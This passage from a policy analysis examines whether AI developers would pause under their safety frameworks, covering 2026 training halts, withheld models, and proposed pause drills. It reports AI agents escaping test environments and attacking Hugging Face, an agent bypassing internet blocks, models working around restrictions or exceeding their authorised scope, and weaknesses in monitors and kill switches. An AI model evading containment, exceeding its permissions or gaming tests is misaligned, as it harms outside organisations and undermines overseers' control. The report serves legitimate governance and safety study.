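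The company said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. This is somewhat plausible, since MASK was not written with programming tools in mind and a developer might sincerely have been thinking of chatbots when drafting the rule. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous when it carries out tasks by itself, as coding models do. xAI had also written the rule only a week earlier, when it presumably knew the coding model was coming, and could have added the exception then. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. xAI may have made the model more honest because of the rule, or it may have trained the model until it passed the test.

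Google DeepMind's nearest case concerns publishing risk evaluations, not switching on safeguards. Its framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and its score on a test of abstract reasoning rose to 84.6%, from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher's group asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had cleared it for release. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, with separate documentation, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, Google delayed publishing the evidence outsiders would use to judge whether the model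 had crossed a threshold. That would be a failure of disclosure, but it does not show what Google would have done about a bad result.

### Why a precautionary activation does not test willingness

When Anthropic and OpenAI switched on extra safeguards as a precaution, they were choosing whether to release a model with or without them. A promise to pause concerns whether to release the model or hold it back. Activating safeguards is a useful test of whether a company looks for danger, takes ambiguous results seriously, and will spend money and staff time on protection. But a company can do all of this without having to decide whether to forgo a product.

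Suppose a new model will earn its developer $3 billion in a year and the safeguards cost $100 million. A committed developer would pay for the safeguards, but a developer that cares only about profit probably would too, because without them it would risk lawsuits, public controversy and the loss of some staff, and because they let it advertise its caution. At a pause trigger, the same developer would have to give up much of the $3 billion. Its earlier decision to spend $100 million is little evidence that it would do so.

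Good preparation makes the test even weaker. Anthropic was already building its Level 3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it released Opus 4, and they were ready when the model was. A committed developer should prepare this way, but it meant that Anthropic never had to choose between its schedule and its policy.

Anthropic had written the policy so that such a choice would seldom arise. If the Level 3 safeguards were late, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, choosing those that changed customers' experience least. It would withdraw the model or delete its weights only if interim measures failed, and it expected that this "should rarely be necessary". It also promised to pause the training of any model as capable as one that needed Level 3, but only until the security half of the standard was in place. An activation would have tested Anthropic's willingness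 to pause if the safeguards had been late and the interim measures inadequate. No activation in 2025 or early 2026 is known to have met both conditions.

Karnofsky doubts that the old policy ever made people sacrifice every other objective to its safety goals. He thinks most of its force came from everyone at Anthropic knowing that the company had publicly declared a goal, so that anyone who endangered it met resistance. Fear of embarrassment can get a company to build good classifiers, but it is much less clear that it can get a company to stop training. Karnofsky does not expect any frontier developer to pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

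### The pressure to judge a model below the threshold

Karnofsky's most important point is about how a promise to pause affects Anthropic's judgement of its own models. When he published his account in February 2026, the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next two thresholds within two years. One was for models that could substantially help a moderately well-resourced state's weapons programme, and the other was for models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. People generally understood the policy to require Anthropic to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it to much the same effect.

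Declaring that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he thought it would bring the public little benefit. He writes that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to conclude that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wishes it had not been in that position. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the same incentive and says it could have given a misleading picture of the risk.

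Karnofsky helped design the old policy and led the rewrite that removed the pause commitment in February 2026, so he had reason to emphasise the old policy's faults. But his statement also gives people reason to doubt Anthropic's past assessments, and a company insider has little reason to invent something that harms the company.

The pressure matters most where the evidence is unclear, and Karnofsky expects it to stay unclear for a long time. He describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. More than nine months after the Level 3 activation, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk from Opus 4 had been high. It had chosen caution despite that doubt, and the burden was manageable. At the next threshold, the same choice would have required a pause, so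 the company's caution in May 2025 is a poor guide to how it would have interpreted equally unclear results there.

An intermediate case came on 10 February 2026, when Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Level 3 security and a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of a misaligned model, but not a pause. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks even though it had determined that the model did not cross the threshold. The determination may well have been correct, but it shows how much room a developer has for judgement, even under a rule that puts the burden of proof on the company.

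This changes how outsiders should read a clean record, meaning a developer has never declared a model to be past a threshold that calls for a pause. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that one of a company's models has actually crossed such a threshold. A committed developer would declare every crossing and an uncommitted one would declare half of them. Then 90% of committed developers and 95% of uncommitted ones have a clean record. The likelihood ratio is about 0.95, so outsiders learn almost nothing from a clean record. If the chance of a crossing rises to 50%, the figures become 50% and 75%. An outsider who was 50% confident that a company was committed should then lower that to 40% on seeing a clean record. As models approach a threshold, a clean record becomes stronger evidence that a developer is uncommitted, unless someone else has checked the tests.

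Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the automatic pause, so that a company could report a high risk honestly without being bound to stop. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, critics answered that the thresholds had never settled when Anthropic would pause, because its leaders could always change the policy if they thought pausing was a bad idea. The objection is fair but does not refute him, and the two claims are more worrying together, because a pause clause that the company can rewrite may distort its risk assessments without ensuring that it will pause. Removing the clause may give outsiders more honest reports, but those reports would not oblige the company to stop. An outside evaluator with access to the models would reduce the distortion and keep the trigger, but only if the developer could not overrule the evaluator's finding.

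### The five questions applied

The table applies the five questions from the previous section to the four cases in which a lower threshold called for the developer to act. The answers are judgements.

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5.3-Codex | Grok Code Fast 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did passing cost an uncommitted developer more than it gained? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not, since the disputed safeguards were optional on OpenAI's reading | Possibly, since passing meant withholding the model |
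| Did someone else fix the timing or baseline? | No | No | No | No, but xAI had published the number a week earlier |
| Could outsiders see the result? | Mostly, though audits stayed private | Partly | Yes, but nobody could settle the dispute | Yes |
| Were the stakes close to those of a pause? | No | No | No | Closer, though for a minor model |
| Were the terms safe from change by the developer? | No, narrowed eight days earlier | No, revised three months earlier | No, OpenAI interpreted them | No, xAI exempted the model |

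The decisions to switch on safeguards for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent look like the easy test described earlier, so each should raise belief in the company's commitment by only a few percentage points. The safeguards for GPT-5 add hardly any further evidence, since OpenAI probably had the same motives both times.

As with other easy tests, failures are more informative than passes. Grok Code Fast 1 was a modest product, and xAI would have lost far less by holding it back than by a real pause. Perhaps 60% of uncommitted developers would have released it anyway, compared with 30% of committed ones, who would have honestly believed that the rule did not cover coding models. On those guesses, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, which lowers a 50% chance that xAI is committed to one in three. GPT-5.3-Codex should count for less, because the rule's wording was at least open to argument and OpenAI reported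 the gap itself.

Activating safeguards at a lower tier would be much stronger evidence if a company had a finished model, lacked the required safeguards, and held the model back until it had them, while a rival went ahead. OpenAI came closer to this when it slowed the release of Astra in the summer of 2026.

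## What did the halts and delays of 2026 show?

Between February and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work on their most advanced models, or held models back from release, at least seven times. Each time, the company gave up time or sales and cited safety as the reason, so these episodes can serve as unplanned rehearsals for a real pause. How much they show about willingness to pause depends on what the company actually stopped, who could check its account, and whether a developer that had not committed to pausing would have done the same.

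### OpenAI's halts in July and August

OpenAI paused its own staff's use of a new model that could work on a single task for a long time. The company explained in July that earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI changed its monitoring to follow whole sessions instead of single actions, wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, according to the trade news site IT Brief UK.

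A much larger halt came in July, after OpenAI agents (models that use software tools on their own) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI says it immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running jobs in which they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then examined the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did other research and customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

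On 7 August OpenAI gave a second reason for slowing down in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws and write working attacks on many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its view the night before, after a few days of testing. It paused the internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls and continued the rest.

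OpenAI wrote on 18 August that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not quantify either. It did estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Many Astra jobs were still on hold at that point. On 28 August the company restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra, but it continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

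OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test OpenAI built to see whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of doing its assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of trials and Astra in none. OpenAI planned to release Astra soon, at first limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

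### What the framework required and what OpenAI did

OpenAI told Axios that it would slow Astra's development until it had the safeguards that its framework requires for a Critical model. By that standard, OpenAI largely did what it had promised. It acted while it was still uncertain instead of waiting for proof, and it stopped the work that lacked the new controls. Six months earlier, it had resolved its uncertainty about GPT-5.3-Codex in a way that allowed a release with fewer safeguards.

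The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because by August the Hugging Face attack had made a lenient finding hard to defend. OpenAI also wrote the new security requirements and judged when it had met them, while preparing to revise the framework. It announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI therefore never said publicly that it had a Critical model with inadequate safeguards, which is the situation a pause trigger describes. It came closest from 7 to 28 August, when it thought it might have a Critical model and was still working on the safeguards.

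OpenAI did not treat permanently withholding Astra as a real possibility either. Within days of its first announcement, it said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It had not yet finished strengthening and testing the safeguards. A company confident in its engineers might reasonably say this, but it means the August slowdown tested whether OpenAI would wait for a fix it expected to arrive.

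### The pause after 20 September

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached the live internet, which the company had meant to block. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued, and confusion followed over whether it should have stopped. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's own account, reports that staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

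A month earlier, OpenAI had published a rule that staff should pause an activity if the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the rule covered this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

This is the clearest evidence from 2026 about a developer's ability to stop. OpenAI had greatly improved its detection. When it replayed the Hugging Face attack through the new monitoring, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents had reached Hugging Face's systems. But an early warning is of little use if the automatic stop fails and nobody is sure who should act. A delay of two and a half hours would hardly matter in a pause lasting months, but this one happened when staff were trying to stop a single run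 and an alarm had already been raised. At a real trigger, they might have to find and stop many runs, as well as copies of the model that colleagues were using for other work.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. It also decided never to resume the affected run, losing whatever it had spent on it, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. ChatGPT and the programming interface for paying customers ran as normal, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese report whose title means "OpenAI again pauses frontier model training".

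Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the strengthened environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. It also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. By OpenAI's count, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, this was "11 days" after the pause began, but that count starts from the incident. OpenAI decided on the wider pause afterwards and announced it on 25 September, so the full stop may have lasted as little as six days.

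Some coverage has confused the sequence of events. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September instead of 20 September, probably because somebody dropped a digit. The earlier date would mean that the pause lasted 29 days, not 11, or that OpenAI waited more than two weeks to act. The headline of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to a different set of events, but OpenAI's incident report ties it to the escape of 20 September, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) notes.

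There is little outside confirmation of the repairs. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

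### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI also withheld Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives the model as an example of what the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

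This is better evidence of willingness than the training pauses. OpenAI was giving up a product within weeks of its planned launch because of results from its own tests. An uncommitted developer might have found a way to read those results as acceptable, and outsiders would have had trouble proving otherwise. But business customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions, and another attack on an outside organisation would have been disastrous for OpenAI so soon after the first. The company also had Astra to sell in the meantime.

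According to the same post, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI can restart work without outside approval.

### Anthropic's Mythos and its summer pauses

In the longest delay of the year, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, according to techtrenches.dev, a software developer's blog that is sharply critical of the company. Anthropic announced in April that the model was too dangerous for the public, and an unauthorised group gained access to it the same day. Amodei wrote in October that waiting had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders cannot check that estimate, but four months is far longer than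 any of OpenAI's halts and long enough for a rival to catch up.

In February, Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause training, so it was not simply following an old rule. A company that cared only about its competitive position would still have had some reason to wait, since calling a model too dangerous to release is a striking advertisement for it. Four months of lost sales would be a high price for that, but Anthropic may not have lost them all, because both it and OpenAI sometimes release models to selected partners first.

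Anthropic's summer pauses followed a pattern closer to OpenAI's. After the Hugging Face attack, it reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three cases in which its models had got into outside systems. On 19 August it still told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, but by the end of the month it had announced one. According to Qianlong, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the settings of some reinforcement learning environments, and paused non-essential training. In its 31 August post, Anthropic described the pause in higher-risk environments as lasting several weeks.

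Moving the engineers is better evidence of commitment than idling the chips, which costs a committed and an uncommitted developer the same (section 2). Having 150 people work on security is worth more to a company that wants the security, and a company that didn't would probably have sent them back to product work as soon as press coverage declined. Outsiders could learn something by asking how many of them were still working on security a year later.

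### The delay nobody could see

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes the passage. Amodei writes that the delay was mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, because the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone the run again if necessary.

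Anthropic's delay is in one respect the most informative of the year, because nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI paused in September when its controls had just failed in a way it could not ignore, whereas Anthropic could have started its run on schedule without any outsider complaining.

Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the schedule. The blog techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when the security and alignment work is finished. It calls this "a pause you cannot see". Meanwhile, Anthropic continued to release new models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and be using its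 chips for post-training, which would leave a natural gap before the next run.

There is some evidence that the delay was real. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, to protect its weights from theft. A company can be sued for a false statement in a prospectus, so the critic at techtrenches.dev accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. Anthropic also filed the prospectus before the run was due to start, or at the latest when the planned month was just beginning, so it did not invent the delay afterwards to explain a run that was already weeks late. Another commenter on LessWrong argued that an employee would probably expose an outright fake.

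None of this settles whether the November date was realistic. Large training runs can start late because chips arrive late, the data is not ready or an earlier model needs more work. Google, Meta and xAI have had late models too, and such delays give a baseline for judging a safety delay. As an invented example, suppose that 40% of large runs start at least six weeks late for ordinary reasons. An uncommitted developer whose run is already late can announce a safety delay without giving anything up, so 40% of uncommitted developers could pass this test. If 60% of committed developers would pass it, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and a 50% belief that the company is committed rises to 60%. If an independent person had confirmed in November that the chips, data and staff were ready, perhaps only 10% of uncommitted developers would still have delayed. The ratio would then be 6, and the belief would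 rise to 86%. The difference gives a sense of how much weaker the evidence is because nobody confirmed Anthropic's schedule.

Anthropic also adopted a shorter, recurring delay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, although safety and security research may continue. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment. Its fixed length makes it easier to judge than "until we are ready". But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work, and techtrenches.dev objects that nobody has committed to checking the 14 days or publishing a log of which jobs used the model. Anthropic would give up little by complying for a few weeks, and the rule would be a better test if the company kept it while a rival was clearly gaining from using its own models immediately.

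### What the share price can and cannot tell

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. If investors were rewarding the company for waiting, its managers gave up little by announcing the delay, and a developer with no commitment to pausing would have been willing to make the same announcement.

The rise is poor evidence for that. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes that many funds copy, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so those funds had to buy the shares. The blog that reported the rise concedes that it cannot tell the two effects apart. Five weeks earlier, the prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month, so careful investors already knew about it. The new information on 30 November was the delay's exact length, the 14-day rule and Amodei's proposals for federal law. Investors may have thought that a company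 with $81 billion of new money could comply with those rules more easily than a smaller competitor. One day's trading in a stock that had been listed for eleven days cannot separate these explanations.

The share price does support the narrower claim that shareholders did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster, so the managers did not have to defy them. A pause at a real trigger, with no end date and a rival selling a better model, could be a very different test of whether managers would accept a falling share price.

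### When outsiders found out

A halt can build trust or expose a failure only if people hear of it, and in most of these cases they heard late. The table lists the dates of the companies' own disclosures.

| Halt or delay | Began | Made public | Ended | End made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | February | April | June | June |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | After the July attack | 18 August | By 18 August | 18 August |
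| OpenAI holds back its largest run | After the July attack | 18 August | 28 August | 1 September |
| OpenAI's September pause | 20 September | 25 September | 1 October | 23 October |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | November | 26 October, in its prospectus | January at the earliest | Not yet |

OpenAI announced its two-week pause only when it was over, so nobody could watch whether it held. It reported its autumn pause within five days but took 22 days to report the restart, in its 23 October post *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For those three weeks, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought its training was still on hold.

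There can be good reasons for such gaps. Announcing a weakness before repairing it helps attackers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that Altman said in September the company would be as open as it could, given constraints such as flaws its agents had found in other companies' products. But knowing when training restarted would not help an attacker much, so OpenAI could have announced the restart on the day and kept the technical details for later.

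Anthropic's pretraining delay is the only one in the table that a company disclosed before or near its start. The disclosure first appeared in a document meant to warn investors, whereas a company that wants credit for a delay would normally announce it more prominently. This is weak evidence that Anthropic was sincere, but its more prominent announcement came eleven days after its shares were listed, which has given critics grounds to doubt its sincerity.

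### Would an uncommitted developer have done the same?

Most of the halts followed incidents, which give a company selfish reasons to stop. An agent that escapes from its test environment endangers the developer's own network, and it may attack organisations that can sue. OpenAI eventually told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any sensible company would pause the affected work until its engineers had found the flaw, whether or not it cared about its safety framework. By contrast, when a test shows that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer's own systems may be working properly, and the harm from carrying on would fall mainly on other people.

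In all these cases, the companies also had reason to think that a few weeks of work would solve the problem. OpenAI knew how to isolate a computer from the internet, even if it had done so badly. The pause that Karnofsky feared under Anthropic's old policy, by contrast, could have lasted for years. Stopping for 11 days to make repairs does not show that a developer would stop if it had no idea how long the repairs would take.

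The halts can be roughly compared by how much of a developer's lead each one used up. If a leading developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, 11 days is about an eighth of the lead and six weeks is nearly half. The four-month Mythos delay would exceed it. Relative losses were probably smaller in the autumn, because the main rivals slowed down together. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's post, commenter RogerDearnaley estimated that safety problems had set OpenAI back by about as much time as Anthropic was giving up. A real pause would be so hard to sustain because a developer would have to watch a rival pull ahead for a long time, and neither company faced that.

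RogerDearnaley, defending Anthropic, argues that it is rational for the company to ask every frontier developer to slow down but refuse to stop alone unless it thinks disaster is inevitable. Stopping alone, he argues, would just give the lead to less careful developers. That may well be sound strategy, but a company that reasons this way is committed to a much narrower promise than the one in the Seoul commitments, and the six-week delay is compatible with its never making the kind of unilateral pause they describe. A second commenter expected Amodei not to fake a pause now, because doing so would waste Anthropic's reputation for little gain, and thought the temptation would come only in the last months before superintelligence. If so, good behaviour in 2026 is only weak evidence of good behaviour in those months.

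Some of the decisions are harder to explain as self-interest. OpenAI paused all its most capable models when only one run had misbehaved, and abandoned that run. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra and Mythos cost each company sales of a model that it could have tried to defend as safe enough. Withholding these models was harder than halting training after an attack like July's, which was probably no harder than the easy test from section 2. As a rough guess, 80% of committed developers and 50% of uncommitted ones would have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which would raise a 50% belief to 62%. For Mythos the figures might be 70% and 40%, which would raise it to 64%. The results for one company should not simply be multiplied together, because the Hugging Face attack and the attention it drew were behind nearly everything OpenAI did after July.

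The prospect of regulation further weakens the evidence from the autumn, because a company that expects new laws has a reason to look responsible while legislators draft them. Amodei wants a government agency to be able to block models that cross a threshold without matching safeguards. An earlier draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was much narrower. According to techtrenches.dev, under that draft only the Commerce Department could have asked a federal judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

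A halt under such a law would be a good test of a developer's ability to pause. Engineers would have to stop the model on a date they had not chosen and prove to a court that they had done so, which would make a repeat of September's failed automatic stop hard to hide. The halt would reveal little about willingness to pause, since a developer that had never meant to keep its promise would also obey the court.

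## What would a pause drill show?

A developer could test whether it can pause by halting a real training run when nobody has found any danger and timing how long the halt takes. There is no public record of a frontier developer doing this, and no published index or safety standard seems to require it, though two companies have promised something close.

### Promises to rehearse

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed its Safety Advisory Group to call for safety drills at least once a year. The drills were supposed to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and test how the company would respond under pressure from its own business and culture. A drill that tested its response to commercial pressure would come close to testing its willingness to pause. But OpenAI did not promise to stop any training in a drill or publish the results, and it replaced the framework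 in April 2025.

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to write procedures for three kinds of emergency, including a pause in training because a model had reached a capability threshold, and to run exercises so that staff would be ready. Anthropic may have held such exercises, but no account of one is public. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no commitment to exercises. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. A drill could rehearse that halt, but it could hardly rehearse deciding that the lead was gone and the halt should end.

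OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a system for stopping research jobs, which the company introduced after an automatic stop failed in September. Every job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with a central service before it generates any output. If somebody has stopped the job, the software generates nothing. The job itself does not have to do anything for the stop to work, and output also stops if the central service breaks down. OpenAI says the halt can take up to 35 seconds after the instruction. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* explains that the delay occurs because the software briefly stores each permission.

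OpenAI's 35-second kill switch is a good basis for a drill, but the company has published no independent test of it and no count of the jobs it has stopped, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The switch works by cutting off model output. This would stall reinforcement learning, but pretraining mostly doesn't need that output, so OpenAI may need another way to stop its most expensive runs. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually try to escape their test environments, but this tests containment, not the kill switch.

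Two works together describe most of the parts of a pause drill, though neither proposes one. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests emergency drills for a hypothetical US government project. The drills would rehearse passing on an alarm, and are modelled on State Department exercises in which staff practise delivering an urgent cable in under ten minutes. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes how developers could all pause when one of them discovers a dangerous model, but does not propose practising this.

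### From the order to the restart

In a drill, the order to stop should come from whoever would give it at a real trigger. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the Safety Advisory Group could only make recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate made the decision, and the board could reverse it. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi wanted each of the four groups, including the team that tests the models, to have a "big red button" that halts work until everyone has had time to think.

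Hastings-Woodhouse would let any technical employee halt a run immediately through a single senior colleague on duty. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where any line worker can pull a cord to stop production. She thinks pausing a run is technically simple but getting permission takes time. If she is right, a drill that starts with the chief executive's order skips the slowest part. Some drills should start with a junior engineer raising an alarm, and an observer should record who hesitated and whether anyone overruled the order to pause.

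The developer then needs a list of the activities a pause would stop. Alaga and Schuett include current and scheduled training runs of the dangerous model, fine-tuning, release, and the development of similar models, but they don't specify how similar a model has to be. A developer preparing for a drill would have to settle that in advance, which is better than having engineers argue about it when a real trigger is reached.

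Before the chips stop, engineers save a checkpoint, which holds the model's weights, the running figures that the training algorithm uses to adjust them, and the run's place in the data. They already do this frequently because hardware fails. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, during 54 days of one of Meta's large training runs. A thief can still copy a saved model, so the drill should include moving the checkpoint to restricted storage.

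The observer should time three intervals: from the alarm to the decision, from the decision to the last machine stopping, and from then until somebody confirms that no copy is running elsewhere. OpenAI's 35 seconds covers only the second interval. The first may take much longer, since OpenAI gives its teams 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An organisation can shorten such delays quickly once it works on them. According to a declassified CIA report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one in the first year of the system behind the State Department exercises.

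Idle chips still cost money, so Alaga and Schuett recommend planning which other projects would use them and not promising release dates. In August 2026, OpenAI similarly ran smaller training jobs and safety tests while its largest run was on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The drill's rules should name the permitted uses of the chips, such as safety research and serving customers, or the company could continue the paused work under another name. Staff also need other work during a pause, and a halting plan should address whether they would stay through a long one.

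At a real trigger, Hastings-Woodhouse would have the technical team make a case to the board that resuming is safe. A drill is not prompted by a real danger, so there is nothing to repair and the run can restart on a fixed date. The team can still practise writing the safety argument, and the observer can check that nobody restarts the run early.

### An hour compared with two weeks

Suppose a developer is 45 days into a 90-day pretraining run on 100,000 chips, each costing $2 an hour even when idle. The company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and expects the finished model to bring in $3 billion in its first year. These figures and the two drills below are invented.

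In the short drill, the company announces that it will stop the run for one hour on a Tuesday afternoon. Engineers save a checkpoint just beforehand and take half an hour to restart. In the long drill, the company has agreed to pause its largest run for two weeks, starting on a date that an outsider picks at random. The order arrives without warning, an hour after the last checkpoint. The table compares both drills with a six-month pause at a real trigger, on the assumption that the company never makes up the delayed sales.

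| | Announced one-hour stop | Unannounced two-week hold | Six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | $0.2 million | $67 million | $874 million |
| Lost work and restarting | $0.1 million | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Delayed sales | None | $115 million | $1,496 million |
| Total | $0.3 million | $183 million | $2,370 million |
| Share of a three-month lead | None | 15% | All of it |

The one-hour stop would set training back about as much as an ordinary hardware failure, and Meta's run had more than eight interruptions a day, so nearly every developer would pass. If 98% of committed developers and 95% of uncommitted ones passed, the likelihood ratio would be 1.03, and a pass would raise the probability that a company is committed from 50% to 51%.

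The two-week hold costs about 600 times as much, or about 8% of what the six-month pause would, but it isn't proportionally more informative. If the company can use half the idle chips for other work, the total falls to about $149 million, which an uncommitted developer might gladly pay to look trustworthy. The hold is worth somewhat more to a committed developer, which expects to need its stopping system one day and wants to find the faults in it. If 80% of committed developers and 55% of uncommitted ones would complete the hold, completing it is about 1.5 times as likely for a committed developer and raises the probability that the company is committed from 50% to 59%. If the company agreed to the hold and then called it off, that probability should fall from 50% to 31%.

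The most useful thing to watch is whether the company cancels. Agreeing to a future hold is easy, but going through with it is harder if the date falls in the week that a rival releases a better model. The chief executive then faces a small version of the choice at a real trigger. If 70% of committed developers and 30% of uncommitted ones would complete a hold in such a week, then completing it raises an observer's belief that the developer is committed from 50% to 70%. A random date would occasionally fall in such a week, but one the company chose almost never would.

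### What nuclear and hospital drills have shown

US nuclear sites have tested their guards with mock attacks for decades. In a June 2003 test at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which stores weapons-grade uranium, guards won all four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted they would lose at least two, and the site's manager was suspicious. The Department of Energy's inspector general reported in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) that two members of the guard force had viewed the simulations of all four attacks shortly before the test, and called the results "tainted and unreliable".

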